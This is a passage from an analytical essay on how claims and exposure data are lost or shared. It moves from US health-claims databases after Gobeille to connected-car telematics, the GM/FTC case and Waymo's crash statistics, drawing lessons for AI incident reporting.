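The databases lost less data than The Incidental Economist's *The Supreme Court's wrongheaded decision in Gobeille* predicted soon after the ruling. It expected them to lose about two-thirds of their hoped-for data, because two-thirds of employers self-insure. But the decision did not affect claims from Medicare, Medicaid, or self-insured state and local governments, which ERISA does not cover, and some private employers kept reporting.

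The usual estimate is that states lost between 15% and 40% of their claims data. It comes from Schneider, who interviewed officials in ten states, surveyed four more, and presented the results in June 2017. The states reported these figures themselves, and Schneider does not break them down by state or separate private claims from public ones, so the range is only a rough indication. One state was receiving more data than before, because the ruling had made employers aware of its database.

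Massachusetts produced a proper count. Hobbs and Medinus (2020), in *Demographic Differences in Massachusetts All Payer Claims Data (MA APCD)*, compared the state's records from before and after the ruling and found three quite different losses:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insured people | 2.3 million | 563,000 (2018) | −75% |
| Private medical claims | 223 million (2015) | 163 million (2016) | −27% |
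| All medical claims | 354 million (2015) | 303 million (2016) | −15% |

All three figures are correct. The percentages get smaller down the table because each row includes more people whom the ruling did not affect. The last figure also slightly understates the loss, because public claims happened to rise by about 9 million in the same year. Without that increase, the total would have fallen by 17%.

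### Who disappeared

The Massachusetts losses were far from random and varied widely by age. A database that lost 15% of its claims at random would still be excellent. Before the ruling, the number of residents in the Massachusetts database was within 2% of the census estimate; afterwards it differed by 24%. Among people with private cover, the database lost at least 40% of children under 15, between 22% and 30% of those aged 15 to 64, and no more than 8% of those aged 65 and over. The split between men and women hardly changed.

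Between 2015 and 2016, the number of self-insured members fell by about 57% among Massachusetts residents and by about 91% among people who lived elsewhere, many of whom presumably worked for companies with staff in several states. This fits Schneider's finding that national employers withdrew more of their data than local employers did, which would be expected if they withdrew partly because of the burden of reporting to many states.

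Hobbs and Medinus also counted the children aged 2 to 17 who visited a primary care doctor and how many of them had asthma as the main diagnosis. The percentages below are calculated from those counts. The last row assumes that few children appear in both groups.

| Children with asthma, of all those seen | Fiscal year 2015 | Fiscal year 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 7,467 of 185,176 (4.0%) | 3,081 of 79,697 (3.9%) |
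| Public insurance | 13,055 of 180,660 (7.2%) | 13,098 of 186,554 (7.0%) |
| Both | 20,522 of 365,836 (5.6%) | 16,179 of 266,251 (6.1%) |

The asthma rate fell slightly in each group but rose in the two combined. Children with public insurance are more likely to have asthma, and they went from about half of the children in the database to 70%. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that asthma was becoming more common. These real records show the same bias that missing firms caused in the invented example of ten companies. Doctors' diagnosis codes changed in the same year, so the small declines within each group may not be real, but the new codes can't explain why the combined rate rose while the rate in each group fell.

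The 16,179 asthma cases left in 2016 were already far more than full credibility requires, so more data would not have helped. A researcher who knew which children had private insurance could correct the combined rate by giving each group its earlier weight. This correction works because the rate among privately insured children barely changed when more than half of them dropped out of the database. If the families covered by the remaining employers had been unusually healthy or sick, nobody could have corrected the rate from the database alone.

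How much the missing claims harm a study depends on its question, and some studies are barely affected. *Poverty and Mortality Risk in Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, which used the Arkansas database, describes the bias as minimal because coverage was similar in the areas it compared. Many patients with this cancer are also old enough for Medicare, whose claims the ruling did not affect. A study of children's health in Massachusetts, by contrast, was close to the worst case.

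### What voluntary reporting recovered

States could still require an administrator to submit a self-insured plan's claims, as long as the employer could refuse. The ruling was meant to spare plans administrative costs, but it made reporting harder even for willing employers. Administrators had been sending all their commercial claims in one batch, without noting which plans came under ERISA. According to the Advisory Committee, after the ruling they had to identify those plans and remove the ones whose employers objected.

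Many employers may never have decided whether to report their claims. The committee could not tell how far they were involved in the choice. In Colorado, most of the self-insured employers that had discussed the matter with CIVHC, which runs the state's database, favoured reporting, according to CIVHC's *Commercial Data in the CO APCD* (2021, since updated). Employers willing to have that conversation are probably more favourable to reporting than average. Sometimes the obstacle was the administrator. Its contract with the employer might not mention the database, its contracts with hospitals might forbid disclosure, and no law obliged it to send the claims even when the employer asked.

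CIVHC estimates that it now has about 25% of the people in self-insured ERISA plans and 50% of all self-insured people in Colorado. The two figures fit together if private employers cover two-thirds of the self-insured and all public employers obey the law:

(2/3 × 25%) + (1/3 × 100%) = 50%

On that assumption, compulsory reporting captures everyone and voluntary reporting captures a quarter. The estimates are rough because Colorado keeps no list of employers that self-insure their health plans. For 2024, the same page gives the number of self-insured people in the database as 1.2 million, while CIVHC's *The Colorado All Payer Claims Database Annual Report* (2026) gives it as 1 million.

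Other states also have large gaps. Vermont's database covered about 60% of commercially insured residents in January 2025, according to Andrews (2025). Minnesota's covers 40% of the private market, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Employer Resources FAQ* (2026). Minnesota has passed a law that requires administrators to tell self-insured employers about the database and let them join. The law makes clear that employers decide whether to join, which should help where administrators were the obstacle.

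The federal government has done less than Breyer suggested. The Department of Labor proposed a regulation in July 2016, but its fate was still unclear when Schneider spoke a year later. In December 2020 Congress passed the No Surprises Act, which set up the Advisory Committee to recommend a standard format for voluntary reporting. A common format should make reporting cheaper for employers, but they can still refuse to report. According to a draft brief from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, 24 states ran all-payer databases in 2025 but still could not compel private self-insured plans to report.

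### Insurers and researchers who still see the claims

Insurers often kept the records that the states lost. Many employers hire a health insurer to administer their plan. *U.S. Health Insurers' "Main Job" vs. "Side Job"* (Lei, 2026) reports that five insurance groups handled 71% of enrolment in self-insured plans in 2021. At Cigna, 76% of the people covered in 2020 were in self-insured plans. An insurer that administers a plan sees the diagnosis, the treatment and the price, just as it would if it were paying.

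The administrator has less reason to act on what it sees. Lei points out that it typically earns a flat monthly fee per member and pays claims with the employer's money, so it gains little by keeping costs down. Employers and patients have sued several large insurers over their conduct as administrators. Aetna, accused of disguising administrative fees as medical charges, agreed to pay $4.6 million to members of plans it had administered. A judge approved the settlement in September 2025.

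Lei wanted to find out whether insurers were using self-insured plans to subsidise their ordinary insurance business. That required complete claims data, which insurers do not have to report for plans they only administer. Lei used enrolment and expense data instead, and could show that insurers with more of one business tended to have more of the other, but not why.

Some self-insured employers choose to give researchers their claims. MarketScan, a commercial research database formerly owned by IBM and now by Merative, collects records from participating employers and health plans. Carman and colleagues report that more than 300 employers contributed, and that the database covered 41.1 million people in its most recent full year. An employer's records can be better for research than an insurer's. *Oral contraceptive use and anterior cruciate ligament injury*, a study based on MarketScan,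 notes that people can stay in the data when they change insurers, as long as the employer or the new plan submits the records.

MarketScan still contains claims only from contributors that chose to share them. Its size alone can't guarantee that it is representative, though IBM described it as large enough to yield a nationally representative sample of Americans with employer coverage. Carman and colleagues caution that databases of this kind may not represent private insurance as a whole. Contributors also choose who receives their data, so an employer can share claims with a research company and withhold them from its own state.

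States therefore lost these claims only when self-insured employers could refuse to submit them. Most of the employers who disappeared from the Massachusetts database in 2016 had already been self-insured the year before, when the database included their claims, and the same administrators went on processing the same bills. Public employers also self-insure but have no right to refuse, and states still collect their claims.

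### How far AI is comparable

Medical claims are among the easiest loss data to pool. Doctors supply standard codes for diagnoses and treatments in order to get paid, and Massachusetts received 354 million claims for a single year. AI losses are much rarer, and no billing system sorts them by cause. Even if a law required developers to hand over their files, someone would still have to decide which failures were alike. States also had Medicare and Medicaid claims to use when private employers withheld theirs, but outsiders have no large public source of data on AI losses if developers do the same.

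AI developers also have less incentive to share records than employers do. Employers can use pooled claims data to compare the prices they pay, and a claim for a child's asthma treatment doesn't implicate the parent's employer in any wrongdoing. An AI developer's record of a harmful failure could be used as evidence against it in court. If only about a quarter of the people in Colorado's private self-insured plans are in a database that poses so little risk to their employers, AI developers will probably volunteer less.

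## Connected cars: the dispute over who may use driving data

Unlike the states in the health-plan case, which lost access to claims data, car insurers still have it because they pay for the crashes. But they often lack a good measure of exposure, meaning how far each car went, how its driver drove, and whether software was steering. Carmakers increasingly hold that information, so they can decide who gets to measure the risk of their cars, even though insurers pay for the losses.

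### From the brake pedal to the premium

Most new cars send data over the mobile network, as right-to-repair campaigners Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly describe in their report *Closing Shop* (2026). The data, known as telematics, includes fault codes, oil life, location and, in some cars, how hard the driver brakes and accelerates.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, investigated data collection by General Motors (GM). The FTC's *Complaint* describes two programs that ran in GM's cars. One sent the car's position, speed, heading and elevation every three seconds from when the driver switched on the ignition. GM's contracts with the buyers of this data called for coordinates precise to about 4.5 inches, and GM eventually ran the program on some nine million vehicles. The other program recorded events such as hard braking, hard acceleration and speeds above 80 miles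 per hour, as well as whether the driver wore a seat belt, and sent them to GM together at the end of the trip.

An insurer can use the mileage directly, because miles are a unit of exposure. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) describes how the insurer Lemonade does this in a few states:

monthly premium = base rate + rate per mile × miles driven

With an invented base rate of $40 and a rate of 5 cents, a driver who covers 1,000 miles pays $90.

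Using braking data to price insurance takes more work. A hard stop costs the insurer nothing and is at most a sign of a near miss. Someone has to match each driver's driving records with their claims to find out whether people who brake hard also crash more often.

Another invented example shows what the insurer gains from driving data. It covers 1,000 drivers, and the average claim costs $5,000. Half of the drivers are careful and have a 4% chance of a claim each year, and the rest have an 8% chance. The insurer can expect 60 claims costing $300,000, so if it can't tell the drivers apart, it has to charge each of them $300 before expenses. With driving data, it can charge the careful drivers $200 and the others $400, and collect the same total. The insurer already knows from its own claims what its customers cost as a group, and it can use the driving data to identify which of them are likely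 to cost more.

### The insurer's app and the carmaker's modem

Insurers were collecting driving data long before carmakers began to sell it. Insurers usually collect it through a device that plugs into the car's diagnostic port or, more recently, a smartphone app, according to *Insurers Highlight Safety Benefits of Telematics and Importance of Customer Awareness* (2024) by APCIA, the trade association of American property and casualty insurers. APCIA points out that drivers know about the collection because they install the device or app themselves. The insurer also decides what to record and can use the same app in different makes of car.

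A carmaker's system needs no installation and can record things a phone can't easily detect, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. But the carmaker chooses what to record, how long to keep it and who gets it. APCIA warned in March 2024 that vehicle data might end up "controlled exclusively by vehicle manufacturers". Two days later, GM stopped sharing its driving data with the two companies that had been supplying it to insurers.

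### General Motors, LexisNexis and Verisk

One of those companies was Verisk, which also runs the large pool of insurance claims. According to the FTC, GM agreed in December 2016 to give Verisk drivers' names and addresses, vehicle identification numbers, and records of trips, mileage, hard braking, acceleration and speeding. It made a similar agreement with LexisNexis Risk Solutions in August 2019. Both firms are consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals and sell them to businesses such as insurers. Their driving reports typically covered six months.

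The records came from drivers enrolled in GM's Smart Driver feature, which the company presented as a way to assess their own driving and earn badges. Many didn't know they had enrolled. At the dealership, a single button accepted both Smart Driver and unrelated maintenance alerts, and the screen did not mention that GM would sell the data. Many drivers learned of the reports only when an insurer refused them cover, cancelled a policy or raised a premium, and sent a notice giving the reason.

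In January 2024, *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill checked the app for her family's Chevrolet, which showed that they were not enrolled. But when her husband asked LexisNexis for his file, it contained details of 203 trips, as Wiens and colleagues recount. Volvoikar (2026) reports that the premium of another driver, Temeika Clay, rose by 80% after GM shared 603 records of her driving. Premiums were rising for most Americans at the time, so the data may not explain the whole increase.

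GM earned about $20 million from the two companies, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026). That is very little for a company of GM's size, and it lost a good deal of trust by making the sales. In May 2026 GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million in penalties, subject to court approval.

The FTC had completed its own settlement in January 2026. GM neither admitted nor denied the main allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* treats possible recipients of the data quite differently:

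| Recipient | What GM may share |
|---|---|
| Consumer reporting agencies | No identifiable driving data for five years; after that, only with the driver's consent |
| Other outside companies, including insurers | Identifiable data, generally only with the driver's consent |
| Companies that GM controls | Data that GM has collected for their use under the same consent rules |
| Outside safety researchers | De-identified data, without consent |

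GM must ask for consent separately for each unrelated service, so it can't again bundle consent to data sales with sign-up for maintenance alerts. Drivers can ask for a copy of their data, have it deleted and, where the car allows it, switch off location tracking. These rules last for 20 years, except for the five-year ban.

### What insurers lost when GM stopped

Insurers still had all their claims data but lost a convenient way to tell GM drivers apart. Previously, a small insurer could buy a report from Verisk or LexisNexis without having to build an app or persuade drivers to install it.

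APCIA and the Consumer Data Industry Association asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would limit competition and burden smaller insurers. The FTC's *In the Matter of General Motors LLC et al* (2026), which collects its replies to public comments, answers that drivers can still send data to their insurers through apps and plug-in devices. The FTC is right that insurers have another way to get the data, but the trade associations are probably right that smaller insurers will find it harder. GM may still deal directly with an outside insurer if the driver agrees, but a large insurer is better placed to negotiate with half a dozen carmakers, and an insurer that GM owned would hardly need to negotiate with GM.

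The loss also affects which drivers insurers can learn from. People who agree to let an insurer monitor their driving are probably more careful than those who refuse, so their data has the same sort of bias as voluntary reports from employers. Smart Driver had enrolled many people who never meant to join. That was unfair to them, but it may have made GM's records more representative of its drivers.

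### What drivers lose when the data flows

Insurers and safety researchers have good reasons to want more data, but so do advertisers, and location records reveal far more about people than how well they drive. The FTC could follow one GM car as it circled a hospital parking garage. A month of data from another showed when its owner left for work and came home. GM let a data broker license location records for uses including outdoor advertising and choosing shop sites, and at one point the licensees could also learn which radio station a driver had on.

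Removing names from location data does little to protect privacy. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, told a court in 2020 that four randomly chosen points in time and space are enough to identify a person with 95% accuracy.

Asking for consent solves only part of this problem, because refusing can become expensive. In the example of 1,000 drivers, suppose that 400 of the 500 careful ones share their data and pay $200. The insurer is left with 100 careful drivers and 500 riskier ones whom it can't tell apart, and it has to charge each of them

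(100 × $200 + 500 × $400) ÷ 600 = $367

A careful driver who keeps their driving data private now pays $167 a year more than an equally careful one who shares it. If nearly all the other careful drivers share their data, the penalty approaches $200. Nobody is forced to agree, but a driver on a tight budget may feel they had little choice.

American state legislators have proposed remedies that *Telematics for Usage Based Insurance* (Raether, 2025) calls inconsistent. Some bills would limit insurers' purchases of telematics data, some would ban its use in underwriting, and others would allow insurers to use it, but not against a driver. This last kind of bill may restrict insurers less than it appears to, because an insurer could set everyone's starting price at $400 and give careful drivers a $200 discount, resulting in the same prices it would have charged without the ban.

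A ban on using driving data can work if it is broad enough. The California Attorney General concluded that GM's sales had probably not raised premiums in the state, because California forbids insurers to set rates from driving data. However, NerdWallet lists California among the states where Lemonade prices by driving behaviour, so either the ban is narrower or the list is wrong. Even a complete ban on use wouldn't have helped the driver at the hospital, whose location GM had already collected and passed on.

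Some consumer advocates see value in driving data. The Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to NAIC Property and Casualty Committee on Telematics* (2025) says telematics can encourage safer driving and reduce insurers' reliance on unfair socioeconomic factors. It also raises concerns about accountability and transparency, and asks state regulators to require figures from the companies and publish a study.

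### Records of a driver and figures for a fleet

Such a study would need much less personal information than an insurer needs to set somebody's premium. An insurer wants records of Temeika Clay's driving to decide whether Clay should pay more. An independent risk assessor checking whether one model crashes more often than another needs the number of miles and crashes for each model, and perhaps for each software version and type of road, but not anyone's name or route.

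The FTC allowed for this by excluding de-identified data from the ban, provided that nobody can reasonably link it to a person, a vehicle identification number or the address where the car is kept. But once GM removes the identification numbers, nobody can match GM's mileage records to insurers' claims.

Somebody would therefore have to match the records before removing the identities, much as the anesthesia reviewers did with insurers' files. For cars, a contractor could receive identified records from both sides and publish only totals. The FTC's order seems to allow GM to hire one, since the order's restrictions on outside companies don't apply to a contractor that works solely on GM's instructions.

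An AI developer's logs may be even more private than a car's location history, because users tell chatbots about their health, marriages and work. Privacy may therefore be a good reason to withhold transcripts from outsiders, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the total number of queries and the number that led to a certain kind of harm.

### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act gives drivers more say over where their data goes. Since September 2025, it has required carmakers to give users access to the data their cars generate and, if users ask, to send it to a company they choose. *The EU Data Act is Here*, by COVESA, an alliance of companies that work on connected vehicles, describes the right as covering mainly raw and pre-processed data, such as sensor signals and vehicle status. The chosen company can be an insurer. *What the EU Data Act and Vehicle Data Guidance Mean for Insurers*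 counts insurance providers among the businesses affected by the European Commission's guidance on vehicle data.

Carmakers must share data of the same quality as their own, according to the law firm CMS. But they don't have to share everything they derive from it, and the line between pre-processed and derived data isn't clear. PFA's *Data Act interpretation guide* (2025), written for the French car industry, treats a speed figure as derived if the carmaker has improved it with readings from other sensors, and does the same for objects that the car's software has recognised. On that reading, an insurer could receive the raw signal from an accelerometer but not the carmaker's best estimate of the car's speed, or its record of a pedestrian in the road when the driver braked. PFA has an interest in a narrow reading of the duty to share data, and it published the guide eight months before the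 Commission issued its own guidance.

The price of the data is also unsettled. Grape Up's *EU Data Act Vehicle Guidance 2025* (2025) explains that drivers get their data free, but a carmaker can charge a business that receives it. CMS notes that the charge must be "reasonable" and that the Act leaves the criteria to later guidelines from the Commission. Even a fee of €5 a month for each car would come to €60 a year, more than a €50 discount for safe driving.

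These gaps are the main argument for a further law specific to vehicles. It could list the data that every carmaker must supply, in one format and at a known price. It could also cover access to the car's functions, such as sending it a command, which the Commission's guidance leaves out, according to MLex's *Carmakers receive guidance on how EU's Data Act relates to vehicle data* (2025). Independent service providers, who compete with carmakers for repairs and other work, still welcomed the guidance. The title of their statement, CLEPA's *Guidance on vehicle data brings fair competition closer*, suggests they think fair competition has not yet been achieved.

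A safety researcher gains less from the right than an insurer does, because it belongs to the user of each car. To get figures for a whole fleet, a researcher would have to recruit drivers one by one and would end up with a sample of volunteers. The Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) has a section on access for governments, but private insurers and auditors can't use that route on their own behalf.

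### Massachusetts and the switched-off modems

Massachusetts voters approved a law in November 2020 that makes greater technical demands than the Data Act. The *Act to Enhance, Update and Protect the 2013 Motor Vehicle Right to Repair* requires each carmaker that uses telematics to install a standard, open platform in its cars from model year 2022. Owners can read the data on their phones and let an independent garage read it too. The law covers only "mechanical data", meaning data related to diagnosis, repair or maintenance, and gives insurers no access. An owner might be able to show an insurer that the brake pads were worn, but not necessarily how the car had been driven.

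The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued before the law took effect. It argued that the required platform did not exist and that carmakers could not comply without breaking federal safety law. The state's attorney general replied that carmakers could comply by disabling telematics in cars sold in Massachusetts, and pointed to two manufacturers that had done so. A federal judge ruled against the carmakers in February 2025, and they appealed.

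Two accounts of the February 2026 appeal hearing differ in emphasis but could both be accurate. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) reports that one judge was "troubled" by the idea of switching telematics off, and that the court noted the importance of telematics for safety. The Auto Care Association's *Massachusetts Right to Repair*, which gives the independent repair trade's side, reports that the carmakers conceded they could safely comply with the law as the lower court had interpreted it. The court suggested mediation, the attorney general refused, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

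Other American lawmakers have moved slowly in the meantime. Maine has a similar law but has postponed its platform deadline to September 2027. In May 2026, a US House committee removed the telematics provisions from a national repair bill, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026).

Two manufacturers obeyed a disclosure law by disabling telematics, which left no data for garages or anyone else to use. AI developers also have some choice about what they log, so a law that requires them to share incident records might also need to require them to keep those records.

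### Tesla Insurance and Lemonade

Some carmakers use driving data to sell insurance themselves. Tesla Insurance offers up to 10% off each month to customers who use Full Self-Driving (FSD) for more than half their miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). FSD is software that steers the car while a human supervises. To give that discount, Tesla has to know which miles the software drove. A rival insurer covering a Tesla would see the repair bill after a crash, but it might struggle to find out whether FSD had been on and would not know how many miles FSD had driven safely.

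Tesla Insurance covers drivers, so it isn't a captive, and who should pay when a car has no human driver is a separate question. But Tesla Insurance still puts the product, the driving data and part of the claims record inside one group of companies. This gives Tesla a commercial advantage over other insurers, because it can identify the customers who are cheap to insure, offer them a lower price and leave the rest to its rivals. Those rivals are then in the same position as the insurer that had to charge $367.

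In January 2026 Tesla opened some of this data to Lemonade, a competing insurer, which announced that it would cut its rate per mile by about 50% whenever FSD was engaged, starting in Arizona and then in Oregon. Outside insurers previously had no access to the data, according to Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*. Lemonade can use it to distinguish miles driven by the software from miles driven by the human, and InsideEVs reports that the pricing can also reflect the version of FSD in the car. An insurer that can distinguish versions could notice when an update makes the software more dangerous, which an average over several years would hide.

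IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut* calls the offer five times as generous as Tesla's own, but the two discounts apply to different things. Lemonade's leaves the base rate alone. Take the driver who pays a $40 base rate and 5 cents a mile for 1,000 miles, and suppose that FSD drives 600 of them:

$40 + 400 × $0.05 + 600 × $0.025 = $75

The bill falls from $90 to $75, or about 17%. That is better than 10%, but by much less than the headline suggests.

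Lemonade's co-founder Shai Wininger said the data showed that FSD made driving about twice as safe for the average driver. Wininger gave no details of the data, according to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software*, which makes the statement hard to check. The roads matter, for one thing. Suppose that humans and FSD both crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million in cities. If 90% of FSD's miles are on highways but only 30% of the humans' are, the overall rates per million miles are

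FSD: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

humans: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4

FSD looks twice as safe, although it is no safer on either kind of road. Lemonade may well have adjusted for this, since it has the data and would lose money if it were badly wrong. That makes its price better evidence than a statement from Tesla. But the discount could also attract new customers, and offering it in two states risks fairly little money.

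Wininger said that neither Tesla nor Lemonade paid the other. Tesla still benefited because, as Reuters pointed out, Lemonade's offer of a discount endorsed Elon Musk's claims about the software when regulators and safety experts had raised concerns. A carmaker whose software crashed more often than its customers did when driving themselves would have had much less reason to show an insurer its data.

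## Automated driving: when the company at fault also holds the evidence

A driver who uses Full Self-Driving still has to watch the road, so after a crash the first claim normally goes to the driver's insurer. A robotaxi has no driver, so anyone it injures has to claim against a company, often the same one that wrote the software, runs the fleet and stores the recordings of the crash.

### From driver to company

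Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot and FSD, the software steers and brakes while a human supervises. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within certain areas and conditions, and nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 robotaxis in several American cities.

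After an ordinary crash, the injured person tries to show that a driver was careless, and that driver's insurer pays. At Level 4, the injured person can sue the fleet's operator, much as they would sue a taxi company, or the manufacturer under product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defects in what they sell. At Level 2, a court may have to divide the blame between a driver who looked away and software that failed to stop the car.

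A software defect is usually harder to prove than carelessness. A bystander can testify that a car ran a red light. An expert trying to explain why the software ran the light needs the camera footage, the record of what the software detected and the details of the software version, all of which the defendant holds.

When an AI developer's agent deletes a customer's files, the developer may owe the customer money, and it also holds the logs. Robotaxis are the closest working parallel, because companies already run them at scale and have to answer for their accidents. They are an easier case than AI agents, because a crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, and few people dispute that miles are a sensible measure of exposure.

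### Who insures a robotaxi

Waymo insures its cars as a group, as a taxi company does, according to Tilia Gode, its head of risk and insurance (Fortune, 2025). It also buys cover for passengers' medical bills from an outside insurer, with no deductible. For its planned launch in Germany, Waymo has partnered with Allianz Partners, part of the insurer Allianz, on fleet and liability insurance, claims handling and safety research (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). An insurer that does all of this should learn a good deal about why the cars crash.

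Waymo does not appear to have published its retention. *Waymo's Driverless Application Is Scrubbed of Insurance Details* (Miller, 2018) reports that in 2018 a reporter obtained Waymo's application to test 39 driverless minivans in California and found that the state had blacked out the insurers' names and the policy limits. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, called for the details to be released and pointed out that the state required at least $5 million in insurance or bonds. A bond guarantees that victims get paid, but the company still bears the loss, so an operator could have met the requirement without insuring the risk.

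It is therefore unclear whether Waymo covers most of its accident costs through insurance or pays them itself. The parallel with AI developers is that the company that is liable also holds the evidence. Nobody has shown that robotaxi companies are largely self-insured. The insurance market is also still forming. Standard liability policies were not written for self-driving cars, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), and insurers have only recently begun to change that.

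### Waymo and Swiss Re

The best evidence from insurance claims comes from two studies by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers in the same ZIP codes. Over 3.8 million driverless miles in the first study, Waymo had no injury claims and 76% fewer property-damage claims than the human baseline. Swiss Re built that baseline from more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, according to Insurance Journal's *New Study Says Autonomous Vehicles Significantly Reduce BI/PD Claims* (2023).

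The larger edition covers 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with a new human baseline of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 88% for property damage and 92% for injuries. The baseline includes many older cars, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent models with driver-assistance features, as Jang (2026) notes in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

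The percentages rest on very few claims:

| | Claims against Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | 92% | 71% to 99% |

The human figures are worked back from the published percentages. The intervals were calculated separately, assuming that Waymo's claims follow a Poisson distribution and that the human baseline is exact. Even at the pessimistic end of the interval, Waymo had less than a third of the injury claims that human drivers would have had. The earlier figure of zero injury claims was much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about four over that distance, and a driver half as dangerous would have had none about 15% of the time.

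Neither company could have produced these results alone, because Swiss Re had the claims and mileage data for human drivers and Waymo had the data on its own claims and driverless miles. An insurer that knew only about the 11 claims could not have said whether that was a lot. But the study did not depend on Waymo buying insurance, since a company that paid every claim itself could have given Swiss Re the same claims and mileage figures if it was willing.

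Waymo had an interest in the answer. Jang's reference list describes the larger study as a joint technical report and names Gode as a co-author, so the person in charge of Waymo's insurance helped to write it. The numbers may still be right, but a company is more likely to publish a study like this when the results are good. Claims can also arrive, or grow, long after a crash. And because the study uses liability claims as a proxy for fault, it may not count a collision in which someone else hit a Waymo.

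The studies also leave out what the claims cost. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants reliable data on frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones. Swiss Re and Waymo supplied only the frequency. A leading underwriter warns in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) that fewer injuries may not mean smaller liability losses in American courts, where juries sometimes award enormous sums. If injury claims fall by 92%, the total cost rises only if the average claim becomes more than 12.5 times as expensive, but a single verdict can be large enough to cause that.

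### Crash reports without miles

The main public source on American robotaxi crashes is the set of reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. For Level 2 systems, the order covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. For higher levels, it also covers crashes that only damage property.

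NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025, effective June 16. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the purpose was to streamline the process. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they report less serious ones monthly. Operators no longer have to report crashes that hurt nobody and cause less than $1,000 of property damage, a change the Automotive Service Association (2025) singles out as significant.

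The order's future has since been uncertain. According to Mondaq, it was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. Truck Driver News reports that in 2026 the agency asked the White House budget office to reinstate the data collection for another three years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory reporting is still essential to the agency's safety work.

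Companies can keep parts of a crash report from the public. Under the reporting rules in force in 2023, they could claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened (Buchalter, 2023). Without those fields, an outsider can learn that a crash happened, where, and how severe it was, but not whether a software update had made such crashes more common.

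The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, ran into this problem when it tried to compare robotaxis with human drivers. It also had to discard about a quarter of the reports because they were duplicates or described incidents that happened off public roads or weren't really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), which left 736. Human drivers don't report every scrape, so the researchers read the narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 89 crashes involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise (GM's former robotaxi business), 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving others, according to Jergler's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

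Those counts can't show whether Cruise was safer than Waymo. If Cruise's cars had driven 10 million miles, 50 crashes would be a rate of 5 per million, and if they had driven 50 million miles it would be 1. Only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so IIHS could work out a rate only for Waymo. The cars had 64 of their 89 crashes with no human supervising, over about 50 million miles:

64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

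The rate for human drivers in the same places was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's was 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes overall, close to the 79% in its own earlier analysis. This is a useful outside check on Waymo's crashes, but both analyses took the mileage from Waymo.

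A crash rate also depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Here are three rates for the same company:

| Record | Events | Driverless miles | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under NHTSA's order, June 2025 to April 2026 (Jang) | 648 | 116 million | 5.59 |
| Crashes a person would report to police, 2021 to 2024 (IIHS) | 64 | 50 million | 1.28 |
| Liability claims (Waymo and Swiss Re) | 11 | 25.3 million | 0.43 |

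The periods differ, but most of the thirteenfold gap between top and bottom must come from the definitions. Dividing Waymo's raw reports by its miles and comparing the result with the human rate of 4.06 would wrongly suggest that Waymo was more dangerous than a human driver.

Incident counts can also mislead about whether safety is improving. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving American self-driving cars fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage grew by a factor of 3.3. The number of incidents therefore nearly doubled even though the rate fell by more than 40%. Some of the fall in the rate may not be real, because the $1,000 threshold took effect halfway through 2025. The mileage is also partly guesswork, based on milestones that companies chose to announce.

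### Pricing a robotaxi from public data

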